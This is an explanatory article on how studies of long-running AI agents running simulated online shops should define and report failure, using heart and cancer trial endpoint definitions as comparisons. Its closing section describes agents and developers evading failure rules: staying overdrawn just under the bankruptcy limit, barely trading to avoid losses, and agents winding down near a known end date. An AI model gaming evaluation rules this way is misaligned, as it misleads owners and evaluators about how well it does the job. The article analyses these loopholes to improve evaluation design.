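| Primary definition, 5 years | 16.4% | 18.2% | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.0) |
| Secondary definition, 5 years | 21.2% | 19.0% | +2.2 (−0.7 to 5.2) |

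At five years, the invasive strategy looks slightly better under the primary definition and slightly worse under the secondary one. Both intervals include zero, so there is no clear difference by then under either definition. The six-month results are less ambiguous, because the invasive group's extra risk is more than three times as large under the secondary definition as under the primary one.

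The definition also changes how the two groups compare over time. Under the primary definition, the invasive group had more events at one year (7.0% against 5.4%) but fewer at two years (9.0% against 9.5%). Under the secondary definition, it had more throughout the five years.

Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, because the committee that judged the events didn't know which group each patient was in. The secondary definition barely changed the conservative group's rate, since few of those patients had an early procedure. *Myocardial Infarction in the ISCHEMIA Trial* (Chaitman, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports more procedural heart attacks in the invasive group, and more under the secondary definition. Deaths, which don't depend on any blood test, were almost equal, at 145 in the invasive group and 144 in the conservative group.

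The SYNTAX trial, which compared stents with bypass surgery, shows a larger shift. *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction following Elective Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* reports the trial's rates of heart attack linked to the procedure under two widely used definitions. The rates were 3.0% for stent patients and 2.1% for surgery patients under one definition, and 5.7% and 16.5% under the other.

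That difference also affected the trial's five-year composite of major heart and brain events. Under the first definition, 37.5% of stent patients and 25.8% of surgery patients had such an event. Under the second, the rates were 38.4% and 36.6%, so surgery's clear advantage almost disappeared.

*Relationship Between the Current Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction and Clinical Outcomes* lists three current international definitions and attributes mixed findings in the field to the differences between them.

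A new definition doesn't always change the conclusion, however. *Consistent Reduction in Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction With Cangrelor* reanalysed a trial of cangrelor, a drug that prevents clotting, in patients having procedures such as stenting. The number of heart attacks varied with the definition, but cangrelor reduced them under every definition tested.

This is probably because both groups in the cangrelor trial had the same kind of procedure, so a looser definition added borderline cases to both. In ISCHEMIA and SYNTAX, the treatments differed in how many borderline cases they produced.

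Agents differ in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol keeps very little cash in the bank, so it often fails under a rule that counts overdrafts, while an agent that writes many emails gives an evaluator more chances to find a false belief. If the pattern from the medical trials also holds for agents, the definition is more likely to affect a comparison between agents with such different habits than one between two versions of the same agent that trade and write similarly. Three heart trials are weak evidence for a general rule, but evaluators can easily check it by scoring the same logs under two definitions.

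## How should a study choose and report its failure event?

Researchers should choose the failure event before they see any results, because the choice can change which agent looks more reliable. The best guide to that choice is the decision that someone will base on the failure rate.

### Matching the event to the decision

| Who is asking | Decision | Suitable failure event | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
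| Owner | whether to leave the agent in charge | net worth below a floor | depends on how unsold goods are valued |
| Insurer | whether to pay a claim | bankruptcy, or a documented loss above a set sum | comes late |
| Researcher studying coherence | whether the agent keeps pursuing the job sensibly | abandonment, a long loop or a persistent false belief | needs judgement |
| Safety team | whether the agent can be trusted with people and money | first serious breach of a conduct floor | ignores whether the business works |

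An owner wants to know about losses while there is still time to act, so a floor is more useful than bankruptcy. An insurer needs an event that both sides can verify from documents. Bank records are easy to verify, but an owner can bankrupt the business by withdrawing money, so the policy would have to count the owner's withdrawals as money still in the business.

An agent's finances are a misleading measure of its coherence. The two GPT-5.5 agents that went bankrupt on day 17 were still working steadily, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that refused to continue was solvent.

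Wang, Wen and colleagues class a malformed tool call that the agent then corrects as an error, not a failure, but they class any unauthorised disclosure of information as a safety failure, whatever the agent goes on to achieve. A safety team should therefore count the first serious breach, even if the agent later behaves well.

No single failure event serves all four, because they can judge the same act in opposite ways. Suppose an agent suspects that someone has broken into its email, so it stops trading and asks for help. A safety team would approve, but an owner who is away for a week would lose a week's sales.

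### Seven choices to make before the first run

A study that names its failure event still has to define it. In *Guidelines for time-to-event end point definitions in breast cancer trials*, Gourgou-Bourgade, Cameron and colleagues (2015) say that the choice of end point depends on the trial, but its definition should ideally be standard. They cite a review in which only 52% of cancer trials in major journals clearly defined their survival end points. *The Statistical Evaluation of Treatment and Outcomes*, on head and neck cancer, asks researchers to state which events count, which compete with them, which lead to censoring and which the analysis ignores.

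The table adapts this advice for an owner deciding whether an agent could run an online shop like those in E-Commerce Bench, starting with ¥100,000.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | net worth is too low, or the simulator declares the shop bankrupt; net worth is all cash plus unsold goods, at purchase price for their first 90 days in the warehouse and at 10% of it after that |
| Threshold | ¥50,000 |
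| Grace period | seven mornings in a row, with the failure dated from the first; none for bankruptcy |
| Data source | the simulator's balances and warehouse counts, not the agent's notes |
| Who judges | software, with two people reviewing any run whose records conflict |
| After recovery | the failure stands, but the run continues where possible and the study reports how many shops recover |
| Stops by people | closing the shop because of losses counts as failure; a stop for an unrelated reason censors the run |

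If new goods are valued at their purchase price, buying stock doesn't look like a loss. The 10% is what an agent gets for its stock when it closes a store. In the Qwen3.5-Plus bankruptcy, most of the goods seem to have passed the 90-day mark during April. Net worth would then have been below ¥50,000 by the end of that month, and the grace period would have run out before the bankruptcy on 11 May.

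The condition lists bankruptcy separately because of cases like GPT-5.5's. Those two agents had probably put most of their money into goods, so their net worth might never have fallen below the threshold.

A study's results can depend on its data source. In one run that Fan and colleagues describe, a fraudulent supplier confirmed an order for 150 packs of ibuprofen and delivered 103. The arrival notice gave only the delivered number, and the agent never compared it with the order. A study that valued stock from purchase orders would have counted 47 packs that weren't delivered. Even simple counts can depend on which rows researchers include. The 90 runs contain 177 overdrawn mornings, or 187 if researchers keep the row that the simulator adds after a run has ended.

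Medical researchers also have to decide how to treat recovery. *Time to deterioration of patient-reported outcome endpoints in cancer clinical trials* reviewed 70 trials with 849 end points that measured how long patients went before reporting worse health. Over half of the trials used the first deterioration, 30% used one that a later assessment confirmed, and 27% used a definitive one, with no later improvement. Some trials used more than one of these definitions. The shop's grace period resembles the confirmed version. A definitive version would suit a study of permanent failure, but researchers could apply it only after observation had ended.

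### What mechanical tests leave open

Software can apply most of the shop's definition without human judgement. Fan and colleagues went further and gave each of ten recurring failure patterns in E-Commerce Bench a single mechanical test that either flags a run or doesn't.

| Pattern | What triggers the test | What a flag, or its absence, can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | ten overdrawn mornings in a row | whether a surviving shop came within a day of the limit |
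| Avoidable overdraft | the bank account is overdrawn while the platform wallet could cover it | whether a withdrawal would have saved the shop |
| Fraud before a deal | any payment to a supplier whose scam raises the price | how much the agent lost |
| Fraud after a deal | any payment to a supplier that ships too little or sends defective goods | whether the loss came from missing goods or from refunds |
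| Repeat dealing with a fraudster | two deals for the same item | whether the agent had any warning before the second deal |
| No bargaining | paying an honest supplier's opening price or more | whether there was room to bargain |
| Rising prices on repeat orders | prices come in a significantly worse order than chance would produce | whether a weaker trend exists across a model's runs |
| Repeated search | the same search twice in a run | whether the agent forgot the result or was checking for changes |
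| Late shipping at the start | a missed deadline cancels an order in the first 14 days | how many orders the agent lost |
| Late shipping at the end | the same in the last 14 days | whether the agent stopped shipping or the year's final accounting cancelled the order |

Bankruptcy has the clearest test, but as Fan and colleagues put it, the test "reports realized ruin rather than fragility". A shop that was overdrawn for nine mornings and then recovered gets the same result as one that was never short of money.

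Tests can also flag sensible decisions. One GPT-5.5 agent bought 12 smartphones from a supplier of defective goods. After selling four with no returns, it ordered 20 more, citing the phones' clean return history. The history was clean at the time because returns take three to seven days to arrive. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from the first batch. The test for repeat dealing flags this run just as it would flag one in which the agent had ignored many returns.

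All 18 models triggered at least five of the ten tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered all ten. Tests like these help show what went wrong, but if a study counted any triggered test as failure, all 18 models would fail, and the result would be of little use in deciding which agent to trust with a shop.

### How well people and models agree

Where a definition needs judgement, as with abandonment and false beliefs, researchers can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

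κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label.

Suppose two judges read 100 runs and decide whether the agent abandoned its job in each. In both rows below, they agree on 90 runs, and each judge flags five of the remaining ten that the other does not.

| | Both say abandoned | Only one says so | Neither says so | Chance agreement | Kappa |
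|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment is common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Abandonment is rare | 5 | 10 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |

When abandonment is rare, the judges agree mostly on the easy cases. The two judges flagged 15 runs between them but agreed on only five. A study of a rare failure should therefore report the full counts as well as kappa.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used kappa to measure agreement on why agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, gradually lengthens tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robotics. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and sorted failures into seven categories, such as planning errors and false assumptions. Kappa was 0.61 between two human annotators and 0.84 between a model judge and one human.

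Both figures come from only 40 failed trajectories. If chance agreement was about 20%, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.43 to 0.79 for agreement between the two humans and 0.71 to 0.97 for agreement between the model and the human. The higher figure also doesn't show that the model judges better than people, since the model may just share one annotator's habits.

Wang, Bai and colleagues call 0.61 substantial agreement. On McHugh's stricter scale, described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, 0.61 is moderate and 0.84 is strong. These labels are conventions, so it is more useful to ask whether the disagreements would change the study's result.

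HORIZON's figures are encouraging, but none of its tasks involves running a business, and its judges knew that each run had failed and only had to explain why. In an ongoing role such as running a shop, judges would also have to decide whether the agent failed and on what day.

Judges also need precise instructions about which date to record. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared 88 runs with human labels, which marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of those runs, the earliest error came before the labelled step. Both dates can be correct, but they give different exposures.

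The same study shows the value of a trial run. When the researchers tested their written instructions on 20 logs, they found 14 points where the categories didn't fit. They also found 26 runs in which a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer by itself. In 21 of these, the existing labels attributed the failure to a different agent. Judges should therefore see the software's error logs as well as the agent's messages.

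### One event, separate curves or a composite

With the definitions settled, a study can report its results in three main ways.

**One primary event with sensitivity checks.** The study names one event in advance, then repeats the analysis with small changes to the definition. For the example shop, it could try thresholds of ¥40,000 and ¥60,000 and grace periods of 3 and 14 days. This gives one clear answer and shows how much it depends on the definition. Committing to one event also limits the temptation to pick whichever definition gives a favourable result. If two equally good agents are compared under five independent definitions, there is a 23% chance that at least one definition shows a difference at the 5% significance level. Real definitions overlap, which makes the chance smaller.

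A study can report **a separate curve for each event**, showing the share of all runs that have had that event by a given day. This serves readers who care about different events, but the events compete, because a run that ends in one can't have another. Suppose 50 of 100 shops go bankrupt, and 40 of the remaining 50 are then abandoned. The curves should end at 50% for bankruptcy and 40% for abandonment. If the study treats the bankrupt shops as censored, the abandonment curve ends at 80%, and the two totals add up to an impossible 130%.

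A composite event gives one number and collects events faster, but more events do not always make a study better at detecting differences. Tolaney, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Standardized Definitions for Efficacy End Points (STEEP) in Adjuvant Breast Cancer*, simulated a trial with 2,000 patients. The new treatment raised the share of patients alive and free of invasive breast cancer after three years from 92% to 95%, and the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting this. They then added new cancers elsewhere in the body to the composite. When these occurred at 1% a year in both groups, the chance of detecting the benefit fell to 81%. When the rate was 2% with the new treatment, the chance fell to 5%.

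A composite failure event works best when every event in it matters to the same reader. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* recommends a composite for colon cancer because it covers all the clinically relevant events.

Most studies of agents should probably choose one primary event and report every other event for each agent in a table. Tolaney and colleagues recommend a similar table for trials of hormone treatments, so that doctors can weigh the events that matter to a particular patient. The table takes little extra work, since the researchers have already collected the data.

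### What cancer researchers learned from standardising

Shared definitions would make studies of agents easier to compare. The DATECAN project (Definition for the Assessment of Time-to-event Endpoints in CANcer trials) shows how hard it is to agree on them. For breast cancer, Gourgou-Bourgade and colleagues asked 35 experts to score from 1 to 9 whether various medical events should count towards 11 end points. In the first round, the experts reached strong consensus on six of the 150 questions.

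After a second round with slightly looser rules, the experts agreed on just over half. A meeting settled all the others except whether a death caused by the treatment counts in breast cancer-specific survival. Two end points with different names also turned out to have the same definition.

The colon cancer panel followed a similar course. According to *Guidelines for time-to-event end-point definitions in adjuvant randomised trials* (2020), its 24 experts agreed on 24% of 72 questions after one round, 57% after two and all of them after a meeting. But the two panels define disease-free survival differently. A new cancer elsewhere in the body counts as an event only in the breast cancer definition. A standard written for agents that run shops might likewise need changes before researchers could use it for agents that manage trading accounts.

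Agreeing on standard definitions doesn't guarantee that studies will use them, either. Tolaney and colleagues checked 11 trials published after a 2007 standard for end points in breast cancer trials. Three followed it fully, four used its definitions under other names, and four used end points it didn't include.

DATECAN's breast cancer guidelines also left out rules for censoring and for collecting data. An agent standard with the same gaps would not settle how to count a shop that its owner closes, or how often to check the shop's balance. Consensus on an early event does not show that it predicts a later loss. Gourgou-Bourgade and colleagues left it to future work to test how well the agreed end points stand in for overall survival. Researchers would similarly have to test whether a persistent false belief predicts bankruptcy before using it as a substitute.

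There is a good case for standardizing names now, while only a handful of simulators exist. If studies that report "bankruptcy" always stated the grace period and which account it refers to, readers could at least see when two studies had measured different things.

### When the agent or its developer knows the rule

An agent that knows the definition of failure can avoid failing without doing the job well. Under E-Commerce Bench's rule, a shop could repeatedly be overdrawn for nine mornings and solvent for one, spending 329 mornings of the year overdrawn without going bankrupt. Under a limit of ten overdrawn mornings in 30, this shop would fail on day 11.

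Other definitions have similar loopholes. If failure means making no sales, an agent can avoid it by making one sale a day. If the agent must review the accounts, it can satisfy that duty by writing a meaningless note each day. If failure means losing more than a set amount, an agent can avoid it by hardly trading, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it won a contest without selling anything. Agents don't have to exploit these loopholes deliberately. The Claude Opus 4.6 shop that survived fifteen scattered overdrafts may just have been lucky.

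Developers can also design an agent specifically to avoid triggering the failure rule, and it isn't always clear whether that is cheating. Ten of the 90 runs had at least one overdraft that money in the platform wallet would have covered. A developer could prevent many of these overdrafts by adding software that transfers the money automatically. That would help an owner, but it would hide the weakness that a researcher comparing how well models manage cash is trying to measure.

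One reason to tell the agent the failure rule is that human managers know the conditions they work under, as a shopkeeper knows when the rent is due and what happens if it is late. If an agent breaks a limit that nobody mentioned, the result partly measures how well it guesses. A clear rule can also prevent needless failures. The Sonnet agent, for example, closed its business because it had misunderstood when it would go bankrupt.

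The argument for withholding the rule from agents is that knowing it may change their behavior. Fan and colleagues told their agents that the simulation would last 365 days, whereas a real shop has no known end date. Missed shipping deadlines led to 46 cancelled orders in the first two weeks and about 108 in the last two. Fan and colleagues attribute the late cancellations to agents winding down while their stores were still selling. Only 11 runs had this problem.

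A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent everything it would be told in the real job, including its debts, deadlines and standards of conduct. Researchers can withhold what exists only for the study, such as the date observation ends and the threshold for counting a failure. They can publish these details afterwards. Developers may then train the next model to meet the published thresholds, so later studies should vary them.

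Researchers could also measure the effect of disclosure by telling the rule to a randomly chosen half of the agents. If the informed agents went bankrupt less often but earned no more, they might have learned to avoid the event without running a better business. This experiment would be expensive. If 11% of uninformed agents went bankrupt, as in E-Commerce Bench, and disclosure halved that rate, each group would need about 390 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
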